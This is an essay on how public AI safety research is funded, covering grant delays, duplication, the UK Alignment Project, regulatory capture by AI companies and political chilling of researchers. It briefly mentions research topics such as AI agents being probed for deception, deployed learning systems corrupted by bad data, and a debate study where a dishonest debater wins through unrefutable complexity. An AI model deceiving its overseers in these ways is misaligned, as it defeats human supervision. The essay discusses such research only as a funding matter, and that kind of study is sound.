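A lower overhead rate doesn't make a laboratory cheaper to run. The university has to find the money elsewhere, do less research, or leave its researchers to do administration that specialists used to do. Charities can pay low rates partly because the government already helps to pay for the buildings. Since 1991, federal rules have capped what universities can recover for administration at 26% of most direct costs, so a university above the cap has to pay for any new reporting rule itself. The best way to reduce overheads is probably to drop rules first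 and then lower the rate, although lowering the rate first is easier to announce.

### When the money comes too late

Delay wastes money if the question has lost its importance by the time the research starts. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published on 30 July 2025, quoted AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warning that progress on alignment was not "happening fast enough". AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions in November. The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the July call, though some teams may have heard earlier.

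Other funders have tried to be faster. For the Challenge Fund, AISI aimed to answer first-stage applications within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for the full proposal, and decide within another four, a total of about ten weeks at most. Astralis promises a final decision within eight weeks. In 2020, Fast Grants, an American charitable programme, aimed to decide on Covid research proposals within 48 hours.

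How much speed is worth depends on how quickly the research goes out of date. If its value halves every h months, then after a delay of t months

value left = 2^(−t/h)

The half-lives below are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer changes.

| Research | Value halves every | Value left after 10 weeks | Value left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the safeguards of one current model | 6 months | 77% | 45% |
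| A monitoring method for today's kind of AI agent | 2 years | 94% | 82% |
| Theory that doesn't depend on how models are built | 5 years | 97% | 92% |

A funder can use these numbers to decide how much care to give up for speed. For the tests in the first row, a rushed panel could choose projects worth 40% less on average and still deliver more value than a slower one. For the theory in the last row, rushing would be a mistake if it made the choices more than about 5% worse. The funder could therefore run a ten-week process for tests and a slower one for theory, but it would then need two sets of procedures and a way to sort proposals between them.

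A study of human debaters shows how long a finding can last. While Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which two people argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. The researchers wanted to know whether honest arguments would win, because a similar contest between AI systems might help people supervise models more capable than themselves. They fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could make a plausible argument so complicated that neither side could find the error in it, and win because the judge heard no rebuttal.

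Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that researchers still have no good solution to this problem. The experiment used no AI model, so later models haven't made it obsolete. Irving also hopes for theories of alignment that ignore the details of today's systems, much as an engineer can describe a steel beam without describing its atoms. According to Business Today, OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing to the Alignment Project, saying it wanted some research that would matter even if today's main methods stop working as models grow.

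Results about a particular model go out of date more easily. Around 2022, Irving worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which mostly answered factual questions and had learned to avoid racist statements. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racist statements in its factual answers but would write racist poems. A grant to test the original model would have paid for a reassuring result that stopped being true after one more round of training.

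Theory may still be urgent despite its slow decay. Irving says systems far more capable than people may arrive in two or three years, though he hopes for ten. If the shorter estimate is right, a seven-month wait uses up between a fifth and almost a third of that time. Theory also takes longer to produce than a test does, so a late start may leave no time to finish. I suspect funders lose more from late theory than the table suggests.

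### Doing it twice, and failing to stop

Two teams on the same problem may look wasteful, but it depends on how likely each is to succeed. If a project has a chance p of success and a second team makes an independent attempt, the second adds

p × (1 − p)

to the chance that at least one succeeds. With p at 2%, the second attempt adds 1.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With p at 90%, it adds only 9. Duplication is therefore cheap for long shots and expensive for routine work, such as building a database that everyone will share. This holds only if the attempts are independent, though a second team that copies the first one's method can at least check its result.

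Publishing what each grant pays for, including projects that failed, is a cheap way to avoid accidental duplication, though it takes researchers' time. A team with a good idea also may not want to reveal it to rivals before starting work.

Competing funds also duplicate applications. OpenAI added its £5.6 million to the Alignment Project instead of setting up its own competition. If a separate competition had attracted the same 800 teams with a similar first form, that stage alone would have cost the teams £1.6 million, or 29% of the money on offer. But when funders share a process, a team rejected by AISI may have nowhere else to go. Several funders with different tastes waste some effort, but they are less likely to all miss the same good idea.

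Resolution, a new research non-profit that Irving co-founded, argues that separation also slows researchers down. If groups working on different approaches exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to build on each other's work. Small groups also have to pay separately for security, and Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who haven't invested in security. If adequate security cost £300,000 a year, ten small teams would pay £3 million between them, while one organisation with ten research groups might pay little more than £300,000.

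Resolution wants to be that organisation, so it stands to gain from the argument. It accepts that many researchers in one building may drift towards the same few ideas, which it says has already happened to safety research inside AI companies. It plans to give its research directors a lot of freedom to prevent this. A government could get some of the same savings by paying for a secure computing facility that many independent teams could use, though it would have to persuade developers to trust everyone who had access.

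A project that has lost its purpose can also waste money for years because nobody is allowed or willing to stop it. Suppose a team has spent £300,000 of a £450,000 grant when a developer releases a free tool that does most of what the team promised. Finishing will cost another £150,000 and add perhaps £50,000 of value. The £300,000 is spent either way, so the funder should stop the project, for a net saving of about £100,000.

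The official in charge may still prefer to let the project finish, because the file will then show a completed project that met its objectives. If she stops it, an auditor will find £300,000 spent and nothing delivered. AISI's final check against the agreed outcomes could reward letting it finish. ARIA changed course in its Safeguarded AI programme when general models overtook the plan, but it had given its programme director the power to do so.

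Funders can reduce the problem by letting teams change their objectives and by asking at each review whether they would start the project today. The reviews need officials who understand the research well enough to distinguish a project that is failing from one that is progressing slowly. Secure salaries for researchers also help, but they cost money. A power to stop projects is also dangerous if ministers can use it against research they dislike.

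### The second round that didn't open

Ministers had promised a second Alignment Project round for summer 2026, and in March the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still telling applicants on its research priorities page to expect it. In August, AISI said a similar programme was unlikely that year. It gave no reason in the notice and does not appear to have explained the change elsewhere.

Lack of money is one possible explanation. In February, ministers said £27 million was available in total, and AISI now says "over £27 million" was awarded in the first round. It therefore seems that a second round would have needed new money, in a year when AISI's budget was due to fall from £66 million to £60 million.

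AISI also lost people who ran the fund. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 461* on 15 June that researchers from AISI's alignment team were helping to start a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two others from that team, with more to follow, and Resolution says the team ran the Alignment Project. AISI needs people like them to advise applicants and support grantees, and it can't replace them quickly.

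The timing fits, but that doesn't prove the departures stopped the second round. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. He called it his favourite job to date and said friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased. AISI may also have decided that smaller academic schemes were a better use of its staff. Without an explanation, a team that missed the first round can't tell whether to wait for 2027 or look for another funder.

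Resolution may itself help some researchers. It wants to raise $100–150 million at first and employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and it may later fund other groups. But it doesn't currently plan to hire those who still need a lot of mentoring, the people a public call open to career changers would have helped most. It also admits that recruiting experienced researchers could leave fewer of them to supervise newcomers elsewhere.

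The best evidence on the effects of funding gaps comes from American medical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues linked university payrolls to tax and census records. Among laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant, they compared those whose renewal arrived more than 30 days late with those whose funding continued. People in the interrupted laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to end up without a job in the US, an increase of about 40%. Around half of these seem to have left the country permanently. People from the interrupted laboratories who kept working in the US earned 20% less than those whose funding had continued.

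These laboratories had expected their funding to continue, whereas most people waiting for the Alignment Project's second round had never received money from it. The laboratories are more comparable to the project's first 60 teams when their grants end, because AISI's published process doesn't include renewal. Suppose a team of four loses two researchers during a six-month funding gap, each researcher costs £100,000 a year, and each replacement takes six months to become productive. The next funder would spend £100,000 while the replacements learned what the old team already knew. Keeping the original two through the gap would also have cost £100,000, but they would have done a year's work between them.

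Bridging grants are therefore good value only for teams that will probably win again, and the funder has to choose before it knows which teams those are. A cheaper step is to announce a future round only when the money and staff are in place, or to say in the announcement that they aren't. This would give ministers less to announce and teams less time to prepare.

The stronger remedy is to commit money to several rounds in advance, but money promised in 2026 for research in 2029 may go to problems that no longer matter. ARIA could redirect £18 million only because it had not yet committed the money to teams. A funder could instead guarantee the dates, staff and minimum budget for each round, and choose the topics a few months before the round opens. It would still have to pay the staff in years with few good proposals.

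## Regulatory capture: how AI companies can come to steer public safety money

A grant programme can be quick, well staffed and easy to apply to, and still fund the research that best suits AI companies. In 2026, these companies help fund some public AI safety programmes, sit on their boards and panels, and own the models that grantees need to study. Whether this counts as regulatory capture depends on how strict the test is.

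### Stigler's claim and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors. His examples included state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out. He wrote that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. His article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers now treat it as the origin of the idea, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A later essay in ProMarket, an online economics publication, objects that "as a rule" claims too much.

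Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too easily. Scholars and senators have long cited an 1892 letter as evidence of it. In the letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railways, predicting that the regulator would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. But the letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

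Under their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging it should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in enough detail that somebody could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

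A company can profit from a rule without having captured the regulator, since the rule may also benefit the public or may be a mistake. Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent to show capture. They admit that this standard will miss some real cases, but they chose it because they think false alarms are much more common.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a programme costs £10 million and would produce £30 million of public benefit if nobody interfered. If company influence cuts the benefit to £15 million, the capture is weak, because the public still gains a net £5 million. If it cuts the benefit to £8 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off closing the programme or replacing it.

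### When the thing captured is a research agenda

An AI company could capture a grant programme's research agenda by influencing which questions get money, which methods count as sound, and which teams do the work. Although a grant programme doesn't regulate anybody, this can still affect regulation later, because a government can't require a test that nobody has developed.

The public interest is easier to identify for a grant programme than for most regulation. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the laws that set up a policy. Few safety programmes were set up by their own law, but most publish their aims. The Alignment Project's aim, for instance, is to fund ways of reducing the risks from misaligned AI systems.

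It is harder to show that a developer changed a fund's priorities. Suppose a fund spends 30% of its money on projects that might give a government reason to delay a model's release. A developer then joins the fund, and a year later the share is 10%. The share may have fallen because researchers submitted fewer such proposals, or worse ones. The drop is suspicious if these projects made up 30% of the sound proposals in both years. Even then, an investigator would need minutes, emails or grant conditions to show that the developer wanted the change and acted to bring it about.

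Stigler worried about companies acquiring rules that keep out competitors. A developer could do something similar by favouring research into safety tests so expensive that only the largest companies could run them, then supporting a law that made the tests compulsory. But Carpenter and Moss think much of the recent concern is about "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules it faces. In a grant programme, corrosive capture would mostly prevent research from happening. It would be very hard to detect, because a researcher who guesses that a topic is unwelcome won't apply, so there will be no rejected proposal to find.

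AI has the features that make an industry prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

### What people in AI policy worry about

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

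Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. Most also did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the questions were about policy rather than grants, so the counts can help identify where to look for company influence but don't measure its extent.

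Several of the methods the interviewees described could influence a research programme. Companies may steer discussion towards technical detail, where they know most and civil society groups can contribute least. They may also promote a measure of harm that suits them. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, when it covers only a small part of the problem. A funder that adopted such a measure would reward work on that small part.

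Companies can also shift a field toward their views without changing anyone's mind. One interviewee said they can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Suppose ten researchers sincerely hold different views, and a developer funds the three whose views it likes. Those three will publish more, train more students and look like better candidates when a public panel reviews their track records.

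A larger and less cautious study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), examined news articles about major AI events and identified 27 known patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. For each pattern, Carpenter and Moss would also ask which policy changed and whether the change harmed the public.

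### Money

According to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) were among the Alignment Project's backers when it opened in July 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by the time ministers announced the grant winners in February 2026. CIFAR reported that AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, was enough for roughly 12 average-sized projects.

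OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets more "already-vetted" projects go ahead. The timing supports this, since applications had closed five months before the announcement and AISI's reviewers had already drawn up the shortlist. Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, also helps administer the gift, which puts some distance between OpenAI and the researchers.

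But the rules that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before OpenAI joined also let each funder apply its own criteria, so a company could have chosen among vetted projects without influencing the vetting. If it picked its 12 favourites from lower down the list, rather than 12 that AISI would have funded anyway, it would have shaped a fifth of the programme. AISI's announcement doesn't match projects to funders, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

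A gift can also influence officials even if it has no conditions attached. When ministers announced OpenAI's contribution, they were promising a second round, and the officials planning it would have known that OpenAI had provided a fifth of the money for the first. If they thought a topic would annoy the company, they might have left it out without being asked. This would damage the agenda, but it wouldn't be capture by the strict test, because the company would have done nothing to cause it.

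One of AISI's selection criteria is how research fits "industry or regulatory needs". Projects that developers want and projects that would help a regulator restrain them can both score well on this, so whether the criterion favours developers depends largely on which needs reviewers have in mind.

### Seats

DARPA gives frontier companies a formal place in AI Forge's forum, and eight of them took part in the workshop where participants reached a consensus on AI Forge's research challenges.

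Consensus can give a lot of power to whoever objects. Suppose any one company could block a topic, and each had a 10% chance of objecting to an awkward one. The chance of the topic surviving all eight would be

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

so more than half of the awkward topics would disappear, even though each company was quite tolerant. DARPA doesn't say how the workshop settled disagreements, and it drew on other sources too. The final list does include subjects that a developer might have preferred to avoid, such as probing AI agents for deception and tracing the causes of failures without the developer's help.

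One of the challenges in DARPA's agenda shows how hard it is to tell whether industry influenced a funder's priorities. It concerns AI systems that keep learning after release, which an attacker could corrupt by feeding them bad data. DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make them secure. Another funder might have paid for research into whether the benefits do outweigh the risks. Developers would gain from DARPA's assumption because they could sell the systems. But the armed forces want software that adapts quickly in combat, and could easily have reached the same view without industry's help.

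The British government is offering up to £40 million over six years, plus computing capacity worth tens of millions, for a Fundamental AI Research Lab. Raia Hadsell, vice-president of research at the AI developer Google DeepMind and one of the government's AI ambassadors, chairs the peer review panel for the selection process, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*. The lab is for AI research in general, though its backers hope it will also make AI more trustworthy and reliable.

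Few people are better qualified than Hadsell to judge such proposals. But her employer, Google DeepMind, does fundamental AI research itself, hires from the same universities, and could use or compete with almost anything the lab discovers. Applicants have to show their best unpublished ideas to a panel led by a senior executive of a company that might want them. A chair can also affect a decision without voting, for example by choosing who speaks first or how long to spend on a weak point. A rejected applicant with a rival approach therefore has an obvious reason to be suspicious, even though none of this shows that Hadsell has favoured or would favour her employer. The government could have avoided this problem by choosing someone else.

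The Alignment Project also has an advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. The UK government lists Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, among the board's seven members. Google DeepMind isn't one of the project's named backers, so a company doesn't have to fund the project to have an employee on its board.

### Access

Grantees usually need the owners' permission to study the most capable AI models. DARPA promises AI Forge's researchers access to such models. The companies in the forum are the obvious source of that access, and they could shape the research by choosing which researchers to help.

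Suppose a panel approves 20 projects, ten of which could embarrass a developer. If the developer gives access to nine of the ten harmless projects but only five of the embarrassing ones, the embarrassing share falls from 50% of approved projects to 36% of those with access. The panel's scores haven't changed, and the developer could give a plausible security reason for every refusal. Researchers will also notice which projects got access, and some will plan their next proposal accordingly.

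Wei and colleagues found a similar worry among their interviewees. One said that when only companies have the necessary computing power, researchers tend to do work that is useful to the companies instead of purely exploratory work.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a more delicate position than a university because it tests developers' models, funds research with money from some of the same developers, and depends on their cooperation. It tells potential recruits that its staff have "priority access to top models". That access depends on developers' goodwill where no law requires them to share a model before release.

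An institute that cares only about the public could still end up being too gentle. Suppose publishing a harsh finding would be worth 5 to the public, on some scale, but would raise the chance of losing access to the developer's next model from 5% to 25%. If testing that model would be worth 40, the expected loss is

(0.25 − 0.05) × 40 = 8

and the institute should keep quiet. If it would also lose a contribution to its grants worth 10, the expected loss rises to 10. The institute would face the same choice with every new model, and might never publish anything harsh.

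Carpenter and Moss include threats among the ways an industry can capture a well-meaning regulator. Their test for capture requires evidence of intent, which a developer would supply if it hinted that it might withhold its next model. If an institute censored itself because it only imagined such a hint, there would be no such evidence, but the public would be just as badly informed.

### Careers

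AISI says its technical recruits include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at both. Such an institute would be difficult to staff any other way, because so few people have trained or tested a frontier model.

Officials also move to AI companies, or may hope to. Suppose an official thinks she has a 20% chance of getting a job at a developer that would pay £150,000 a year more than she earns now. That chance is worth £30,000 a year to her on average, and she might not want to risk it by leading a hostile investigation. But a developer may be most eager to hire the official who found the most flaws in its models. Someone who left a company because of its attitude to safety may also judge it more harshly than a professor who has never worked there.

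Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After helping to found the French AI start-up Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Other interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem in American AI policy, though several expected it to become one once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts have no ties to the industry and wouldn't take a job in it.

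Shared careers can produce shared assumptions, which are harder to deal with than an official who wants an industry job. If everyone at a funder has worked at a frontier developer, they may all assume that somebody will build much more capable systems and that research should make those systems safer. They could be right, but a proposal on how to verify an international halt to AI development might strike them all as unrealistic, and nobody would think to challenge that judgment.

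### What sponsorship does to results

Medicine has the best evidence on how company money affects research. In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and his colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The figure comes from 25 of the 75 papers they reviewed, according to *Standardization of laparoscopic intraperitoneal onlay mesh repair for incisional hernia*, a surgical paper that cites the review. If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so, with a range of 70 to 82 based on the confidence interval.

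An earlier edition of the review, based on 48 papers, also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms and more likely to recommend the treatment. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that the review covered clinical research and that much less is known about basic science.

Mixing company money with other money may help, but it doesn't guarantee neutral results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison includes no trials without company money, so it can't show whether 80% is still too high.

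These figures could have an innocent explanation. Companies may run large trials mainly on drugs that have already done well in small ones, in which case their products really would succeed more often. But companies may also compare a drug with a weak alternative, or leave disappointing results unpublished.

How far this applies to AI safety depends on the research. The closest parallel to a drug trial is a developer paying an outside company to evaluate its model just before release, when one bad result could badly damage the developer. Some of the people Wei and colleagues spoke to doubted that AI auditors are independent enough. A grant to develop a safety benchmark is less similar, though a sponsor would still prefer a benchmark on which its own models score well. The theoretical work that the Alignment Project funds is the least similar, because OpenAI gains little from any particular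 answer to a question in complexity theory and its money reaches the researchers through a government programme.

The drug studies also measure bias in findings, whereas capture of a research agenda affects which questions get studied. A programme that funds only honest studies can still be captured if it never funds the ones a company fears.

### Why keep companies involved

Shutting companies out would have drawbacks too. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties between agencies and industry can give an agency better information, increase compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that hostile relationships have also led to very bad results. One should therefore compare a close relationship with the realistic alternatives, not with an ideal regulator that is fully informed and independent.

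The argument for taking developers' advice is strong when research is useful only if they adopt it. Suppose a monitoring method would be worth 100 if developers used it. Without their advice, it has a 10% chance of fitting their systems, so its expected value is 10. With their advice, the chance rises to 40%, but they steer the design away from features they dislike, which reduces the method's value to 75. Its expected value is then 30. This would be weak capture if the steering was deliberate, but the public would still be better off accepting it.

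Involving developers has less benefit and more risk when research might justify delaying a release. The main user of such research is a regulator, so developers' advice does little to improve its chances of being used, and their influence is more likely to remove the parts that could justify a delay.

OpenAI says that developers are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, but that they have no advantage over outsiders in many kinds of useful inquiry, such as conceptual and theoretical work. Public funders could accept this distinction and invite developers to advise on the first kind of project while leaving them out of decisions about the second.

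### Charities and schools of thought

Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of the regulated industry, but they accept that unions or activists who value something more than the public does could also twist policy. A charitable funder might do the same to a safety programme. Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Halcyon Futures all back the Alignment Project. A charity concerned mainly with human extinction could use a modest contribution to pull public money away from risks that worry most taxpayers more, such as fraud or unsafe medical advice. (The White House's influence over the US government's AI testing centre is a different problem, because elected politicians are supposed to direct government agencies.)

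An academic school of thought could have more influence than any donor. Two of the seven advisers to the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, stress provable guarantees of alignment in their statements for the institute. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, one of the grantees. The institute says the advisers guide the programme's direction, while separate reviewers assessed the proposals. LawZero may well have been one of the best applicants. But the institute's page about the board lists the advisers' jobs and not their interests, so readers have to find the connection themselves and can't tell how the institute handled it.

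Members of a school who steer money towards their own methods usually think they are serving the public, so the strict test would clear them even if they were wrong and the programme spent £27 million on an approach that failed. The test is good for deciding whether to accuse somebody, but a funder designing a programme needs a lower threshold, because it can easily prevent a conflict of interest and doesn't have to prove that the conflict would have done harm.

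### Which cases meet the strict test

| Case | Influence on record | Did the agenda move away from the public interest? | Did a company intend that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS provide support | Not shown | Not shown; OpenAI says it has no influence on selection |
| AI Forge | Eight frontier companies helped to agree the challenges | Not shown; there is no earlier list to compare | Not shown; they took part openly, at the government's invitation |
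| Fundamental AI Research Lab | A Google DeepMind vice-president chairs the panel | Not shown | Not shown |
| AISI's tests | It needs developers' models and hires their former staff | Not shown | Not shown; this would need evidence of a threat |
| Mistral and the EU's AI Act | A former official lobbied for an exemption | Disputed, because people disagree about what the Act should require | Yes, in the sense that it lobbied for its own benefit |

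None of the grant programmes meets the test. The Mistral case comes closest because it includes a deliberate attempt to change a rule, but it concerns legislation rather than research money.

A programme may be captured even if it fails the test. Carpenter and Moss say the best American candidate for capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry until the government abolished it. Even there, they say, proof of industry action and intent is hard to find, despite congressional hearings on the subject. AI grant programmes have had no such hearings, and most are less than two years old.

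### Four safeguards

Nobody seems to have compared safeguards against capture in AI safety grants, so the main way to judge them is to reason through how each would work in the cases above.

**Blind pooling** means that donors pay into a common fund, don't see the applications and have no say in how the funder spends the money. AISI's rules let each partner use its own criteria, and blind pooling would close that gap. Some partners might then give less. CIFAR, for instance, supports only Canadian projects, so a strict pool would have to exclude it or make an exception for public bodies.

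Pooling donations doesn't stop officials from worrying about the next one. A company could address this by committing five years of funding at the outset, with no right to withdraw it. OpenAI would have much less influence if it gave £5.6 million over five years this way than if it gave the same amount once with a chance of more to come. A levy on developers would reduce their influence further, since they would have to pay regardless of what the research found.

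**Recusal** means that panel members step aside when a proposal affects their employer. It works well when conflicts are rare and specific, such as an application from a reviewer's former student, but badly for an executive whose company has an interest in nearly every proposal. If Hadsell stepped aside whenever a project might help or harm Google DeepMind, she might chair very few of the discussions. Recusal also comes too late to affect the agenda, because somebody has already written the list of topics by then. Developers' staff could instead tell the panel what is technically possible, answer questions, and leave before it compares proposals.

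A funder could publish conflicts of interest at little cost, listing each reviewer's employer, shareholdings and recent grants, and which donor paid for which project. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence on policy. One also said that government ethics offices review conflicts in AI less rigorously than in older industries because they don't know the companies well enough. The published list might therefore be incomplete, and readers may not know what to do with it.

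Transparency in grant-making would be more useful if funders also published how their agendas changed. For example, DARPA could release each draft of its six-monthly list of challenges and note who asked for each addition or deletion. If companies repeatedly asked it to remove work on deception, and it repeatedly agreed, outsiders would have much of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require. Companies might make their requests privately instead, but that would be harder with eight of them involved.

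**Guaranteed model access** would deal with the problem that most directly affects researchers. The government would negotiate one standard agreement with each developer before choosing any projects. Every grantee who passed a security check would get the same access for the length of the grant, whatever their results, and the developer could not veto topics. The developer could ask for a short delay before publication to fix a dangerous flaw, but not for changes to the findings.

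Developers have little reason to sign such an agreement unless they get something in return. Membership in a forum such as AI Forge is useful to them, so governments could require them to sign before joining. AISI has no comparable membership to offer in exchange for testing new models. It would need a law that gives it access to them, or a public commitment from each developer specific enough that people would notice a breach.

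## Political control of grants and the chilling of dissent

A government that pays researchers' salaries can discourage their criticism without banning it. They only have to suspect that they could lose their next grant by speaking out. Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies have cancelled thousands of research grants since 2025 and the White House has taken closer control of the government's AI testing centre.

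### What it costs to speak

Suppose a researcher has a finding that would embarrass her funder. She will publish it if

v > p × (1 − a) × G

Here v is what speaking is worth to her, p is how much she thinks speaking would raise her chance of losing the grant, a is the chance that she could replace the money elsewhere, and G is the grant money she has yet to receive. Suppose G is £300,000 and she would pay £10,000 of her own money to see the finding published, so v is £10,000.

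| Her situation | p | a | Expected loss | Does she publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several funders, clear rules, grants end only for misconduct | 1% | 60% | £1,200 | Yes |
| The same rules, but one funder dominates the field | 1% | 10% | £2,700 | Yes |
| One funder, and vague rules | 5% | 10% | £13,500 | No |
| One funder, vague rules, and grants that officials can end at will | 15% | 10% | £40,500 | No |

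Nobody has cancelled anything in this example, and the funder may not mind the finding, because p is only her guess. Vague rules raise her guess because she can't tell what would count as an offence. A power to end grants at will raises it further because officials wouldn't have to find an offence.

The finding could be worth £1 million to the public, but she compares her own £10,000 with her own expected loss. Companies underfund research for much the same reason.

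Her university may have more to lose than she does. If it receives £50 million a year from the government and her speaking out raises the risk of losing it all by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is £50,000. A nervous dean might ask her to keep quiet even if she has no grant.

Purely random cancellations would chill speech less, since silence would offer no protection and p would be close to zero. But researchers can seldom tell whether a cancellation was random. In spring 2025 NIH ended every award in FIRST, a programme for university faculty. According to *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*, NIH wrote in the notices that the award "no longer effectuates agency priorities", whatever the faculty members studied. Someone reading that notice could conclude that her speech has no effect on her funding, or that anything she says might affect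 it.

### The researchers on a congressional list

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists after a political attack that took away none of their funding. In July 2003, Republican congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October, congressional staff meant to ask NIH about ten grants but sent the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed every grant on it, defended them all and continued to fund them.

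Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers in 2005 and 2006, then surveyed all 162 affected by the controversy, of whom 82 (51%) replied. About half of the respondents (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of NIH proposals. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." About a quarter (24%) went further, including 17% who had dropped a study or decided not to renew one and 7% who had reframed their work to avoid sensitive populations. Four people changed jobs or careers, one of whom left academic research.

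More researchers changed their wording than changed their subjects, which makes sense because rewording is much easier. NIH's own project officers often recommended it. Most of the researchers considered the changes cosmetic, but they made the work harder to find. Kempner points out that nobody can now use a keyword search to check whether NIH went on to fund less research on sexuality. An AI safety funder whose grantees disguised their topics would have the same trouble describing its own portfolio.

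However, ten per cent of the researchers felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety or anger. Many of these people still censored themselves. Only about a third thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen, perhaps because the rest trusted their precautions. All but eight had already applied to NIH again. They told Kempner that only federal grants were large enough for the studies they wanted to run, which is a case where a is low.

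Kempner says the study can't prove that the controversy caused the changes. People were recalling decisions two or three years old, and there was no comparison group. Those who replied may also have been unusually angry, while three people declined because they feared a subpoena. But even if none of the 80 who didn't take the survey changed any wording, about a quarter of the researchers involved did.

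### After the 2025 cancellations

*The ship is going down and we are powerless* (Mastej, Do and Salles, 2025) reports that before 2025, American agencies rarely terminated grants, and almost always for misconduct. According to Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, in 2025 NIH and NSF cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants they had already awarded, and made about 25% fewer new awards than in the previous ten years. Of the researchers Ithaka S+R surveyed, 8% had personally lost a federal grant that year. The American Institute of Physics asked a broader question in its own survey, and 19% of respondents said they had lost funding for a planned activity because of recent policy changes.

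Far more people have changed their behaviour than have lost a grant. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* republished the results of a survey of scientists and engineers. Over half said that since January 2025 they had reviewed or adjusted key words in proposals because they feared consequences for their work or career. Almost half had reframed a topic, 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans for research. The share who abandoned plans is about twice what Kempner found, as one would expect after real cancellations, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

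In an example of reframing from Government Executive (2026), federal researchers who study how weather affects soybean diseases can describe the disease and leave out the climate. The experiment might be identical, but someone who later wants to know how a warmer climate will affect crops may never find it.

Some of the self-censorship has other causes. One in five of Ithaka S+R's respondents had avoided certain topics, but the question was about state laws and policies, including those on teaching "divisive concepts". Changing federal grant rules wouldn't necessarily reverse that avoidance.

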